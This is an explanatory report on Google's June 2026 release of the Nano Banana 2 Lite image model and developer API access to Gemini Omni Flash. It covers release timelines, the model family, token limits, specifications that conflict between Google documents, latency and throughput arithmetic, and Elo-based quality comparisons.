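# Nano Banana 2 Lite and developer access to Gemini Omni Flash: Google's June 2026 image and video release

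## What Google released on 30 June 2026

Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash are generative AI models from Google. Nano Banana 2 Lite makes still images from written descriptions and edits images that the user supplies. Gemini Omni Flash makes short video clips with sound and edits existing clips. Both take instructions in ordinary language. In one of Google's demonstrations of Omni, the whole instruction was "Make the sculpture out of bubbles."

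On Tuesday 30 June 2026, Google launched the image model Nano Banana 2 Lite and gave outside developers their first access to the video model Gemini Omni Flash. Google's *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash* presented the two as a pair, with which a developer can quickly make a picture using one model and animate it using the other. Later accounts often put the release in July because many news reports came out the following day, but Google's own records confirm the June date. Gerstenhaber (2026) announced both models to business customers in *Bringing speed and strong cost performance to the market with Gemini Omni*, dated 30 June. Google's (2026) developer release notes have an entry for each model on that day and none for 1 July.

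Only the image model was new.

### How Omni Flash reached developers

Google had first shown Gemini Omni Flash on 19 May, at its annual I/O conference. With its announcement, *Introducing Gemini Omni*, the company began rolling the model out to AI Plus, Pro and Ultra subscribers worldwide, in the Gemini chatbot app and in Flow, its filmmaking tool. YouTube users got it free from the same week, in YouTube Shorts and the YouTube Create app. Google promised developers and businesses access "in the coming weeks". *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API* notes that they waited six weeks.

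Until then, developers had no API (application programming interface) for the model. An API lets a developer's program send requests to a model and get the results back, and the developer is billed for each request. In the Gemini app, a person types an instruction and waits for a clip. Through the API, a furniture shop's software could send the model a thousand product photographs overnight, each with its own instruction, and put the clips on the shop's website without anyone opening a Google app. A company can therefore build a product on an API more easily than on somebody else's chatbot.

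June was the first time developers in general could use Omni Flash, but a few firms had access earlier. The advertising group WPP told Gerstenhaber that it had received early access and built the model into its own marketing platform.

At launch, the API was more limited than the consumer release in one respect. It accepted no audio references, although Google had said in May that Omni would accept voice recordings as reference material.

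### General availability and preview

Google released Nano Banana 2 Lite straight to general availability, the stage at which it offers a model as a stable product. It released Omni Flash as a public preview, so any developer could use it, but Google might still change it.

Companies using Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform could buy "provisioned throughput" for the Lite model from the first day. This is capacity reserved in advance, so that heavy demand from other customers doesn't slow a company's own requests. Google said only that the option would come soon for Omni.

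Previews also tend to end abruptly. Two older image models, Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro, left preview on 28 May 2026, and Google scheduled the preview versions to shut down on 25 June. Developers thus had four weeks to change the model's name in their programs. Similarly, Google released a stable version 1.1 of Omni on 27 August and scheduled the preview to end on 30 September.

The Lite model has a longer guarantee. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Google will not retire it before 28 June 2027, almost exactly a year after its launch. But generally available models don't always last that long. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a running copy of Google's notices, gives 3 December as the date from which Google sends all requests for Omni 1.1 to its successor, version 1.2, fourteen weeks after 1.1 came out as a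 stable product.

### The Nano Banana family

"Nano Banana" is Google's nickname for its Gemini image models. There are now five, and their names don't make clear which one replaces which.

The original Nano Banana came out in late August 2025 and brought more than 10 million new users to the Gemini app within weeks, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*. Nano Banana Pro, built on the larger Gemini 3 Pro model, followed on 20 November. Nano Banana 2 came out on 26 February 2026. In *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model*, Fortin and Alessio (2026) pitched it to developers as a way to produce sophisticated images in bulk.

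At that point Google recommended Pro for jobs that needed the greatest factual accuracy and Nano Banana 2 for jobs where speed came first, as SiliconANGLE's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 with speed, image quality improvements* (2026) reported. With the June release, Nano Banana 2 Lite took over the fast, high-volume work. Google now described Nano Banana 2 as the "generalist workhorse", with the best balance of performance and cost, and still recommended Pro for complex professional jobs. It called the original Nano Banana its "legacy model" and advised developers to move to Lite.

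Lite succeeds the original Nano Banana, not Nano Banana 2 as its name might suggest. Nano Banana 2's successor, Nano Banana 2.1, arrived on 6 October 2026. Google describes it as keeping the speed and cost of Nano Banana 2 while improving visual quality, text rendering and character consistency between edits. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text and more accurate edits* that Google moved Pics, its image-editing app, to the new model in mid-November.

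| Model | Formal name | First release | Job Google gives it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Nano Banana | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | August 2025 | None; Google advises moving to 2 Lite | On Google Cloud until March 2027; unclear on the Gemini API |
| Nano Banana Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Image | November 2025 | Complex professional work where accuracy matters more than speed | On offer |
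| Nano Banana 2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | February 2026 | General use | Still on offer, but Google advises moving to 2.1 |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | June 2026 | Fast, high-volume work | On offer |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | Gemini Nano Banana 2.1 | October 2026 | General use, in place of Nano Banana 2 | On offer |

The last column is based on several notices. On 26 October Google Cloud added an option to save images directly to cloud storage for Nano Banana 2.1, Nano Banana 2, 2 Lite and Pro, so all four were in service then. The notices that Releasebot copied from 27 October to 3 December include no withdrawal of an image model. oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）* (2026), a Japanese list of retirement dates updated on 29 November, lists no Nano Banana model among the shutdowns due by the end of January 2027.

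Google deprecated Nano Banana 2 on the day 2.1 appeared, meaning the model still works but Google wants people to stop using it. Google named no shutdown date for the Gemini API. For Google Cloud customers, Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)* listed the retirement date as 28 May 2027 or later.

Google Cloud had planned to retire the original Nano Banana on 2 October 2026, but on 14 September it postponed the date to 15 March 2027 for companies on the Enterprise Agent Platform. For the Gemini API, which most smaller developers use, the evidence conflicts. Digital Matters' *Gemini Shutdown Dates This Fall* (2026), published on 29 September, still listed 2 October as the shutdown date. But on 18 September Google had written that its Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay in service until further notice, though only for existing customers. The original Nano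 Banana is formally a 2.5 model, but the replacements Google recommended in that notice were general-purpose Flash models, not image models, so Google may not have meant to include it. The assurance didn't last for two of the other 2.5 models, which Google deprecated in early November. Developers who still use the original through the Gemini API therefore can't count on it remaining available.

### Where people can use the two models

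Developers can use both models through the same three services. Google AI Studio is a website where they can try a model before writing any code. Finished programs use the Gemini API. The Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform offers the models to companies through Google Cloud, with extras such as reserved capacity.

On the consumer side, the Lite model spread much more widely. Google began adding it on launch day to:

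- the Gemini app
- AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search
- Google Photos
- NotebookLM, a tool for working through one's own documents
- Flow
- Stitch, a design tool for app and web interfaces
- Google Ads

Google announced the model for NotebookLM together with a new feature, Short Video Overviews, as 9to5Google's *NotebookLM adding Short Video Overviews with Nano Banana 2 Lite* reported. Omni Flash remained in the Gemini app, Flow and the two YouTube products, where it had been since May. The Gemini app and Flow are therefore the only consumer products on Google's launch lists that have both models.

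Some people will use the models through other companies' products. Adobe said it was bringing both to Firefly, its AI studio for creative work, and Figma, which makes design software, praised Lite's speed on its Weave canvas. Google published both statements in its own announcement, so they are weak evidence of how well the models work, though good evidence of where they are being adopted.

### Tokens, 1K images, latency and Elo ratings

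Google's launch chart compared Lite with rival image models by Elo score, latency and cost per 1K image. These terms need explaining, as does the token, which the bill depends on.

A token is the unit used to measure a model's input and output. In text, it is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Images and video are also measured in tokens, so Google can charge for text, images and video on one scale. Google also sets size limits in tokens. According to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite image*, the Lite model accepts up to 65,536 tokens in a request and returns up to 4,096.

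Lite produces images only at 1K resolution, while Nano Banana 2.1 can also produce 2K and 4K images. A 1K image measures about 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or roughly a million in all. A 2K image is twice as wide and twice as high, so it has four times as many pixels, and a 4K image has sixteen times as many as a 1K image.

The term "1K" has already caused one serious mistake. Google charges $0.034 per 1K image, or a little over three cents for one picture. APH Networks' *Google Rolls Out Nano Banana 2 Lite, a Faster, Cheaper AI Image Generator*, a repost of an eWeek article, gives the price as $0.034 per 1,000 images, which is a thousand times too low.

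Google says Nano Banana 2 Lite generates an image from text in four seconds. That figure is its latency, the time from sending a request to receiving the result. Throughput is the number of results a system delivers in a given period. A service that takes a minute per image can still deliver thousands an hour if it works on many at once, but it would be too slow for interactive work such as sketching.

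An Elo rating measures which of two models people prefer. Voters see two outputs for the same request and pick the better one, and a formula turns many such choices into a score for each model. If A and B are the two models' scores, then the expected share of votes for the first model is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half the time. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 400 points to about 91%.

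A small lead in points makes little difference to the share of votes. Around the launch of Nano Banana 2, the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave it 1,233 points for image editing and gave Nano Banana Pro 1,250, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*. The exponent is then (1,233 − 1,250)/400, or −0.0425. By the formula, a person shown one edit from each would choose Pro's about 52% of the time, even though Pro ranks clearly higher on a leaderboard.

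Only the difference between two scores is meaningful, since adding 100 points to both leaves the result unchanged. Scores from different leaderboards therefore can't be compared, and neither can a model's ratings for editing images and for making them from scratch. The votes also record what people liked, which isn't always what was correct, so an attractive diagram with a wrong label can still win.

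## How Nano Banana 2 Lite makes and edits images

### From prompt to picture

Suppose a furniture shop wants a picture of a new armchair in a sunny living room. Its program sends Nano Banana 2 Lite a written description (the prompt) and a few photographs of the chair. The model reasons briefly about the scene and returns a 1K picture, with text if the shop wants it.

Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, the main guide for developers, advises describing the scene in sentences, because a list of disconnected keywords almost always gives a worse picture. It also advises describing what should be in the picture rather than what shouldn't, such as "an empty, deserted street with no signs of traffic" for a street without cars. The guide lists 15 languages in which the Nano Banana models work best, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Vietnamese.

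The shop can attach up to 14 images. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image (Nano Banana 2 Lite)* (2026) gives a limit of 7 MB for a file sent in the request and 30 MB for one already in Google's cloud storage. Each image uses 1,120 of the 65,536 tokens the model accepts, so attaching 14 uses 15,680 tokens, just under a quarter of the total, and leaves room for a long prompt. The shop could also attach a PDF, such as its catalogue.

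Google allots all 14 of Lite's reference images to objects. Nano Banana 2 takes up to ten objects and four characters, meaning people or figures that should stay recognisable. Nano Banana Pro takes six objects, five characters and three examples of a style. Google doesn't give a number of characters for Lite, but the model accepts photographs of people, and one of Google's demonstration apps uses it to place a user's selfie at famous landmarks. The guide describes Lite as "not optimized for multiple reference inputs", so using fewer than 14 will probably work better.

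Developers can choose between two levels of thinking, minimal and high. Minimal is the default and gives the fastest response, but it doesn't turn thinking off entirely. The model card for Lite has a column of test results headed "No thinking", which presumably refers to the minimal setting. According to the guide, Google's Gemini 3 image models can make up to two trial images while thinking, to test the composition, and the last of these becomes the finished picture.

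By default, a reply can contain both text and images, though a developer can ask for images alone. The model can alternate the two, as in an illustrated recipe, but it doesn't always produce the number of images requested. A 1K image takes up 1,120 output tokens and a reply can hold 4,096, so three images fit, with 736 tokens left over.

If the developer doesn't specify a shape, the model matches the shape of the attached image, or makes a square if no image is attached. "1K" describes an image's total number of pixels better than its width. A widescreen image is 1,376 by 768 pixels and a long banner is 3,072 by 384, but both have a little over a million pixels, as the square does.

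### Editing over several turns

To edit a picture, the developer sends it back with an instruction, and the model generates a new picture based on the old one. The model has no separate layers to adjust, unlike a designer working in Photoshop.

One of the guide's examples starts with a photograph of a living room with a blue sofa. The user tells the model to change only the sofa, to a vintage brown leather one, and to keep the rest of the room the same, including the pillows and lighting. Google calls this semantic masking because the user describes the area to change in words rather than drawing a mask around it, as in older software. A further instruction could then make the lighting in the edited room slightly warmer.

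The model needs the earlier exchange to handle a follow-up request. In one method, the developer's program stores the conversation and resends all of it, including images, at every turn. It must also return the "thought signatures", encrypted records of the model's earlier reasoning, exactly as it received them, or the request may fail. A later version of Google's *Nano Banana image generation* describes a simpler method using the Interactions API. Google stores the history, and the program sends only the new instruction and the identifier of the previous exchange. In Google's example, the developer requests an infographic about photosynthesis, then the same graphic in Spanish with nothing else changed.

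At 1,120 tokens a picture, the input limit would fit 58 earlier pictures from this history if they came with no text. Quality is more likely than space to limit repeated editing. Google's developer page advertises "fast multi-turn local edits", such as swapping colours, adjusting backgrounds and making stickers, but both versions of the guide warn that Lite isn't optimized for "multi-turn sequential editing". Both statements can be true if Google means that the model handles a few small changes well but not a long series that builds on itself. Google recommends Nano Banana 2.1 for conversational editing, and it is probably the better starting point for a developer who expects many rounds of changes.

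A few follow-up prompts can still fix a mistake. TechRadar's *Google's Nano Banana 2 Lite reworks AI image-making in just 4 seconds* (2026) describes a six-panel comic, made with Lite, about a businessman who swaps briefcases with an alien. The man's briefcase was missing from the second panel and appeared twice in the third. The reporter fixed this with a little more prompting and found that easier than writing a more detailed prompt at the start.

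### What the model lacks

The lack of 2K and 4K output seldom matters for a web page or a phone screen, but it does in print. At 300 dots per inch, a common standard for good printing, a square 1K picture is less than three and a half inches wide. TechRadar suggests working out the prompt in Lite and then using it in Nano Banana 2 for the final version.

The model also lacks grounding in Google Search, which lets the larger Nano Banana models look up facts before generating an image. Google's examples of grounding include a five-day weather chart for San Francisco and a graphic of the previous night's Arsenal match. Lite's knowledge cutoff is January 2025, so it can't supply the forecast or the score. Developers can instead look up the facts and include them in the prompt. Lite also supports function calling, in which the model's reply can include a request for the developer's program to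 run a task, such as fetching a forecast.

Lite also can't open a web address in a prompt, run code or search a developer's stored files. It doesn't support caching either, so a long input that a developer reuses is processed again with every request.

### Where Google's specifications conflict

Google describes Lite's limits in several documents, and they don't agree.

| Specification | Model card | Developer documentation | Google Cloud |
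|---|---|---|---|
| Input limit | Up to 1 million tokens | 65,536 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
| Output limit | 4K tokens for images, 64K for text | 4,096 tokens | 4,096 tokens in one place, 32,768 in another |
| Video as input | Mentioned in the description, absent from the list of inputs | No | Yes, at one frame per second |
| Resolution | 1K, mentioned in passing | 1K, but one table adds 512 pixels | 1K |
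| Shapes | Not given | "14", followed by a list of ten | 14 |

The biggest conflict is over the input limit. The model card's million tokens is about fifteen times the other figure, 65,536, and a developer who relied on it could design a program whose requests the model would reject. The card's figure probably comes from the base model, since Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite Model Card* (2026) gives the same limits of a million tokens of input and 64K tokens of text output. Cloudflare, which offers the model through its own service, gives 65,536 in its listing, *Nano Banana 2 Lite*, and that is the safer number to plan for.

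The "4K" output limit in the model card means about 4,000 tokens, not 4K resolution. That is enough for three images per reply. Google Cloud also lists a limit of 32,768 tokens, which would allow 29, but its main limit and the developer page both give 4,096, so a program shouldn't depend on getting more than three.

The 512-pixel size listed for Lite also looks like an error. Google's guide states elsewhere that only Nano Banana 2 offers it, and Lite's table has the same sizes and token counts as Nano Banana 2's. It's less clear whether Lite accepts video input. Google Cloud specifies 70 tokens for each frame, which suggests it does, but the developer guide restricts video input to Nano Banana 2, so anyone who needs it may want to test it first.

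### What Google has disclosed about the design

According to the model card, Google built Lite on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a fast, cheap model for tasks such as translation and classification. Google trained Lite on its own TPUs (tensor processing units), chips it designed for machine learning.

The card gives few other details about the design. For the architecture and training data, it refers readers to Flash-Lite's card, which refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the larger model on which Google based Flash-Lite. But Flash-Lite produces only text, so Google had to add or enable image output in a further step. Google doesn't explain that step in either Lite's card or Flash-Lite's.

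*Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API* describes Lite as a multimodal transformer, which means it uses the type of neural network behind most language models and handles images as well as text. It also notes that Google has withheld details of the training data and the number of parameters, the learned values whose count is the usual measure of a model's size.

Google also hasn't said how Lite produces pixels.

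### Two published routes to an image

Researchers have published two main methods for models of this kind to generate images: token prediction and diffusion. Google has not said which one Lite uses, or whether it combines them.

Token prediction treats a picture rather like a sentence. An encoder divides the picture into a grid and replaces each part with a token from a fixed vocabulary of visual patterns. The model learns to predict these tokens in order, each from the prompt and the tokens before it. For a picture of n tokens, the probability is

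P(picture | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | t₁, prompt) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁, prompt)

A decoder then converts the finished grid into pixels. OpenAI's first DALL-E, from 2021, worked this way, using a 32-by-32 grid of 1,024 tokens for each picture. Because each token depended on the earlier ones, the model had to run 1,024 times in sequence. A smaller model does less arithmetic in each run, so it finishes the picture sooner. Predicting many tokens in one run also saves time. In *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024), Keyu Tian and colleagues had a model predict a whole coarse grid at once, then progressively finer grids up to full detail.

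Diffusion starts from random noise, like the static on an old television, and removes it step by step. In training, researchers mix a real picture with a known amount of noise:

noisy picture = √a × clean picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The picture is almost clean when a is close to 1 and almost pure noise when a is close to 0. The model learns to estimate the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise, then repeatedly estimates the noise and removes part of it. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the picture, then convert the result to pixels.

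Each step runs the whole model, so the total time is roughly proportional to the number of steps. If a step took a tenth of a second, 40 steps would take four seconds and four steps would take 0.4 seconds. Simply skipping steps tends to spoil the picture, so researchers train a second model to do in one step what the first did in several. In *Progressive Distillation for Fast Sampling of Diffusion Models* (2022), Tim Salimans and Jonathan Ho, then at Google, used this method to cut the number of steps from as many as 8,192 to as few as four with little visible loss of quality.

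In *Transfusion* (2024), Chunting Zhou and colleagues trained a single transformer both to predict text tokens and to make images by diffusion.

Google counts every 1K image from Lite as 1,120 tokens, but this number looks more like a billing unit than a record of how the model works. Google uses the same count for both 1K and 2K images from Nano Banana Pro, even though a 2K image has four times as many pixels. Google also says that Lite needs much less TPU computing, which would fit a smaller model, fewer steps or both.

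### How long an image takes

Google has published three different claims about Lite's speed. In its launch post, Google said the model generates images from text "in 4 seconds". On the same day, Gerstenhaber told Google Cloud customers that it takes "as little as four seconds", which makes four seconds the best case. He added that edits may take slightly longer. On its developer page, Google promises less than two seconds.

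The best independent timing supports the four-second time. K-Dense, a company that tested image models for scientific work, had four models make 60 figures each, three for each of 20 prompts. Lite's median time for a 1K figure was about 3.8 seconds, against 49.0 seconds for OpenAI's GPT Image 2, so four seconds is close to Lite's typical time. Scientific figures are also a hard test because they need labels and exact structure. But this is one company's test, with only 60 figures from Lite, and the median doesn't show how long the slowest requests took.

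Other reports give similar times but are less rigorous. TechRadar's reporter estimated the wait at about four seconds without formally timing it. Artlist's *Nano Banana 2 Lite* advertises around five seconds per image, but Artlist sells creative tools and was one of Google's launch partners, so it has an incentive to make the model look fast.

The figure of less than two seconds has no such support. Google calls it "end-to-end" latency on the developer page, so it must include network time. But Google also says there that it was "targeting" this speed, so the figure may be a design goal rather than a measured result. Until someone measures it, developers should plan for four seconds, and for longer with edits or high thinking. Google doesn't give separate times for edits or high thinking in the launch post or on the developer page.

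Lite's speed advantage over Nano Banana 2 is less certain. Google DeepMind quotes the head of Weekend, which makes a voice-controlled television game, as finding Lite about 2.7 times faster. At that ratio, Nano Banana 2 would take almost eleven seconds to make an image that takes Lite four. TechRadar's reporter mentioned waits of up to a minute, but for Nano Banana 2 and most other image generators as a group. Nano Banana 2 can make images from 512 pixels to 4K and has the same two thinking levels as Lite, so these sources may have timed quite different jobs. Demand on Google's servers could also explain some of the gap.

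A like-for-like comparison would need the same prompts, resolution and thinking level. The latency chart on Google DeepMind's product page, which uses Artificial Analysis data for 1K images, is closer to that standard. Artificial Analysis' *Image Model Comparisons* defines generation time as the seconds a model takes to generate one image through an API.

### How many images an hour

At four seconds per image, a program that waits for each image before requesting the next gets 900 an hour, so a thousand product pictures would take about 67 minutes. At two seconds per image, it would get 1,800 an hour.

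Most programs that need many images won't wait like this. They send several requests at once, and then

images per hour = 3,600 × requests in progress ÷ seconds per image

Sending ten requests at a time would produce 9,000 images an hour and finish the thousand images in under seven minutes, though each image would still take four seconds.

Google's rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given period, eventually stop this growth. If the limit were 100 requests a minute, for example, the program could get at most 6,000 images an hour, and sending seven requests at a time would be enough to reach that limit. Beyond that point, neither more parallel requests nor a faster model would raise the total.

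Developers who don't need images immediately can use Google's batch processing, which has higher rate limits but may take up to 24 hours. This would suit a shop preparing next week's catalogue. For an app whose users are waiting for their images, the reserved capacity that Google Cloud sells is the better option.

Rate limits hardly matter when one person is using the model. TechRadar's reporter got about a dozen versions of a farmers' market scene in a few minutes. At four seconds each, generating them took less than a minute, and the reporter presumably spent most of the remaining time looking at the pictures and typing the next request.

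## How good the images are

People like the pictures Nano Banana 2 Lite makes from written descriptions almost as much as those from Nano Banana 2. It is weaker at editing, where people prefer Nano Banana 2 by a wider margin. Google's own raters and an independent panel agree on both points.

### Google's side-by-side ratings

The most detailed results are in Lite's model card. Google had people compare models' pictures side by side and turned their choices into Elo ratings. It rated nine models: Lite (with and without thinking), the original Nano Banana, Nano Banana 2, Nano Banana Pro, OpenAI's GPT Image 2, SpaceXAI's Grok Imagine Image Pro, Black Forest Labs' Flux 2 Pro, ByteDance's Seedream 5 Lite and Tencent's Hunyuan 3. Three groups of tasks involved making a picture from text, and ten involved editing. Six of the 13 give a fair idea of the whole:

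| Task | Lite, no thinking | Lite, thinking | Original Nano Banana | Nano Banana 2 | GPT Image 2, low setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text-to-image | 1,055 ± 6 | 1,059 ± 7 | 929 ± 6 | 1,080 ± 6 | 1,122 ± 6 |
| General editing | 954 ± 9 | 983 ± 9 | 893 ± 8 | 1,062 ± 8 | 1,122 ± 12 |
| Character editing | 1,018 ± 5 | 1,026 ± 6 | 924 ± 5 | 1,044 ± 6 | 1,054 ± 8 |
| Editing with up to five characters | 1,034 ± 9 | 1,020 ± 8 | 802 ± 10 | 1,103 ± 8 | 1,122 ± 11 |
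| Text editing | 968 ± 10 | 961 ± 10 | 823 ± 11 | 1,107 ± 10 | 1,178 ± 16 |
| Social media trends, editing | 968 ± 15 | 996 ± 13 | 1,009 ± 11 | 1,036 ± 12 | 1,120 ± 20 |

The number after each ± sign is the margin of error. Where two models' ranges overlap, their order is uncertain. Google doesn't publish the number of voters or the prompts, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison.

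If Google uses the usual Elo scale, Lite's score of 1,055 against the original's 929 means that people would choose Lite's picture about 67% of the time. They would choose Lite's picture over Nano Banana 2's 46% of the time and over GPT Image 2's 40% of the time.

Lite trails Nano Banana 2 most in text editing. It scores 968 points to Nano Banana 2's 1,107, so it would win about 31% of comparisons between the two.

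GPT Image 2 came first in 11 of the 13 groups, even though Google tested it only at its low setting, which gives up some quality for speed and a lower price. Lite came third of nine in general text-to-image, behind GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2.

### Making pictures and editing them

With thinking turned off, Lite trails Nano Banana 2 by an average of 19 points across the three image generation groups, though it is slightly ahead in one of them, images based on social media trends. Across the ten editing groups, it trails by an average of 78 points. These gaps correspond to Lite winning about 47% of the comparisons for generation and 39% for editing.

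The editing gap varies with the type of edit. Lite is 26 points behind when it edits a single character, about the same as in general text-to-image. It is 93 points behind when it changes a picture's style, where it ranks seventh of the nine models, and 95 behind on edits that the user marks by drawing on the picture.

Google doesn't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that an edit can go wrong in two ways, because the model can fail to make the requested change or can alter something else. A voter who can see the starting picture will notice if an edit to the sofa also changed the curtains, but a picture made from text has no earlier version to compare it with.

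Lite scores higher than Nano Banana Pro, a larger and more expensive model, in general text-to-image (1,055 points to 1,018), but lower in all ten editing groups.

### Replacing the original Nano Banana

When Google recommended Lite in place of the original Nano Banana, it promised developers "immediate benefits across key performance dimensions". The ratings mostly support this. With thinking off, Lite scores higher than the original in 12 of the 13 groups. Its biggest lead is 232 points, on edits with up to five characters, where people would choose Lite's version 79% of the time. Its smallest lead is 15 points, on changes to objects and surroundings, where the margins of error overlap.

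The exception is the group called "Social Media Trends - Editing", which presumably covers the picture crazes people copy online. Lite scores 968 and the original 1,009, a gap too wide for the margins of error to explain. This looks like a regression, although Google says it tested popular uses of the older models to make sure that Lite had no "noticeable regressions". The loss is modest, since a 41-point deficit means that people would still choose Lite's edit 44% of the time. With thinking on, Lite scores 996, close enough to the original to count as a draw. Developers whose apps put users' selfies into the latest craze have good reason to compare the two models on their own pictures before switching, and to try Lite with thinking on.

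For most other work the case for switching is good.

### How much thinking helps

Thinking doesn't help Lite much on most tasks. Across the 13 groups, it raises Lite's score by an average of six points, which would shift the share of votes by less than one percentage point. In seven groups, the difference is eight points or less in either direction.

The gain from thinking is clearly larger than the margins of error in only three groups: general editing (29 points), visual design (20) and changes of style (19). A 29-point gain corresponds to only about 54% of the votes. Lite scored lower with thinking in three groups, including text editing, but these drops are small enough to be due to chance.

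The default setting is therefore a sensible place to start. Thinking helped most with general editing, so it is worth trying for edits that go wrong without it. However, Google's raters judged which picture they liked, and thinking might matter more for a diagram with many facts to get right. Google says in the card that it tested factuality with an automatic rater, but it doesn't publish those results, or its results for editing over several turns and for text in different languages.

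### What public voters preferred

Arena is a public website where visitors vote for one of two pictures without knowing which models made them. In early July 2026, Lite was fifth on its text-to-image board with 1,250 points, according to *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API*. It was just ahead of Nano Banana Pro, which had 1,245. GPT Image 2 led with 1,386.

Lite's five-point lead over Pro is almost meaningless as a measure of quality, since it implies that Lite would win 51% of their comparisons. It is more impressive given that Lite is a small, cheap model. Lite trails GPT Image 2 by 136 points, which matters more because it implies that people would choose Lite's picture about 31% of the time.

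Artificial Analysis runs a similar test with different voters, recruited through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in online studies. It also counts votes the public cast before January 2026, but Lite came out after that, so all of Lite's votes came from the recruited panel. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, in a version whose newest models date from September 2026, Lite was 13th of 165 models with 1,094 points. Nano Banana 2 had 1,124, Pro had 1,100 and the original Nano Banana had 986. On the *Image Editing Leaderboard* from about the same time, Lite was 25th of 79 with 1,043 points, compared with 1,108 for Nano Banana 2 and 986 for the original.

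### Why the scores can't be combined

These sources give the same model very different scores. Nano Banana 2 scores 1,080 for general text-to-image in Google's card, 1,124 on Artificial Analysis, and 1,263.8 on Arena, according to rgb.ir's *Nano Banana 2*. In Google's own comparison, Lite beats Nano Banana 2 46% of the time. Comparing Lite's 1,250 on Arena with Nano Banana 2's 1,080 in Google's card would instead give Lite a 73% win rate.

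Each organisation picks its own starting point for scores. Artificial Analysis appears to fix one model, FLUX.2 [dev], at exactly 1,000 points and measure the rest from there. The prompts, voters, rival models and settings also differ. For example, Google tested GPT Image 2 at the low setting, while Artificial Analysis lists it at high. The scores are easy to mix up because Google publishes its own ratings in the card but uses Arena's in the charts on Google DeepMind's product page.

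Even one organisation's scores can shift over time. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* reported that when Nano Banana 2 came out in February, Artificial Analysis gave it 1,264 points for image generation and gave Pro 1,220. By the autumn, both scores had fallen by more than 100 points. The models probably hadn't become worse, and the decision to stop counting new public votes may explain the drop.

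Google's cards have the same problem. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the February card for Nano Banana 2, reports a score of 1,021 for Grok Imagine Image Pro on style changes, ten points behind Nano Banana 2. In Lite's card, four months later, Grok scored 948, 98 points behind Nano Banana 2. Google may have used different prompts or a different version of Grok, so even the gap between two models can depend on the test.

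A fairer way to compare the sources is to work out each one's preference rates separately. This table gives the share of votes that Lite would win, using Google's general categories without thinking:

| Lite against | Google's raters | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Original Nano Banana, making pictures | 67% | 65% |
| Nano Banana 2, making pictures | 46% | 46% |
| Original Nano Banana, editing | 59% | 58% |
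| Nano Banana 2, editing | 35% | 41% |

Google chose its own prompts and had an interest in the outcome, but an independent panel reached nearly the same result, which is the best reason to believe Google's ratings. The only sizeable difference is in editing, where Google's raters rated Lite lower relative to Nano Banana 2 than the panel did.

### Lite's position in late 2026

Lite has slipped down the rankings since July, largely because many new models have come out. Of the 12 models above it on Artificial Analysis' text-to-image board, seven appeared in July or later. Without them, Lite would be sixth, about where it ranked on Arena in early July. In editing, 11 older models were already ahead of it, and 13 newer ones now are too.

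Nano Banana Pro lost places on Arena while its score barely changed. It had 1,245 points in early July and 1,246.0 when rgb.ir later recorded its score, but by then it ranked 12th. Arena's text-to-image board grew from 66 models on 3 June to 88 by late November.

OpenAI has kept the lead throughout. The Rundown AI reported that two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-Image-2.5 had taken the first two places on Arena, ahead of GPT Image 2. The new versions had only about 3,000 votes each, against nearly 79,000 for GPT Image 2, so their order was still uncertain.

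Lite's exact place on Arena at the end of November is unclear. It wasn't in the top 15 for art prompts on 29 November, when the 15th-place model scored 1,258 (Arena, 2026). Google's highest-ranked model was Nano Banana 2.1, in 13th place with 1,274 points, and Nano Banana Pro was 23rd. These scores cover only art prompts, so they can't be compared with Lite's overall score from July.

Lite was also missing from the top 15 in the ranking Arena published on 16 November for edits that combine several images. Nano Banana 2.1 was sixth and Nano Banana 2 was tenth. This fits the other evidence on Lite's editing and Google's warning that Lite isn't optimized for many reference images.

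Lite no longer stands out for quality at its price. Meta's Muse Image and Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6-Flash both cost less and score higher on Artificial Analysis. In image generation they lead Lite by 18 and 11 points, respectively, though Microsoft's lead is within the margins of error. In editing they lead by 74 and 82 points, which is a real difference.

### Smaller tests and academic benchmarks

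IMG.LY's *Nano Banana 2 Lite Benchmark Results* rates particular skills, which preference votes show little about. IMG.LY, which sells image-editing software, had Lite make 111 pictures, three from each of 37 prompts. Lite scored 4.9 out of 5 for text accuracy, 4.8 for composition and 4.7 for following the prompt. Its average quality score was 4.19, level with Nano Banana Pro's.

Lite did badly on colour accuracy, scoring 2.9, and scored zero for transparency. All nine attempts at a transparent background failed, so a shop that wants stickers or T-shirt designs will probably have to remove the background with another tool. For companies with strict brand colours, where the colour score matters, IMG.LY recommends Nano Banana Pro. It also considers the original Nano Banana "still competitive", so colour may be another reason to test Lite before switching.

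An AI model, Claude, judged composition and how well the pictures followed the prompts, and no panel of human experts has yet checked its scores. Some samples are also very small, with only nine pictures for colour. IMG.LY sells an editor for repairing AI-made pictures, which gives it a reason to point out faults, but anyone can easily check the failure on transparency.

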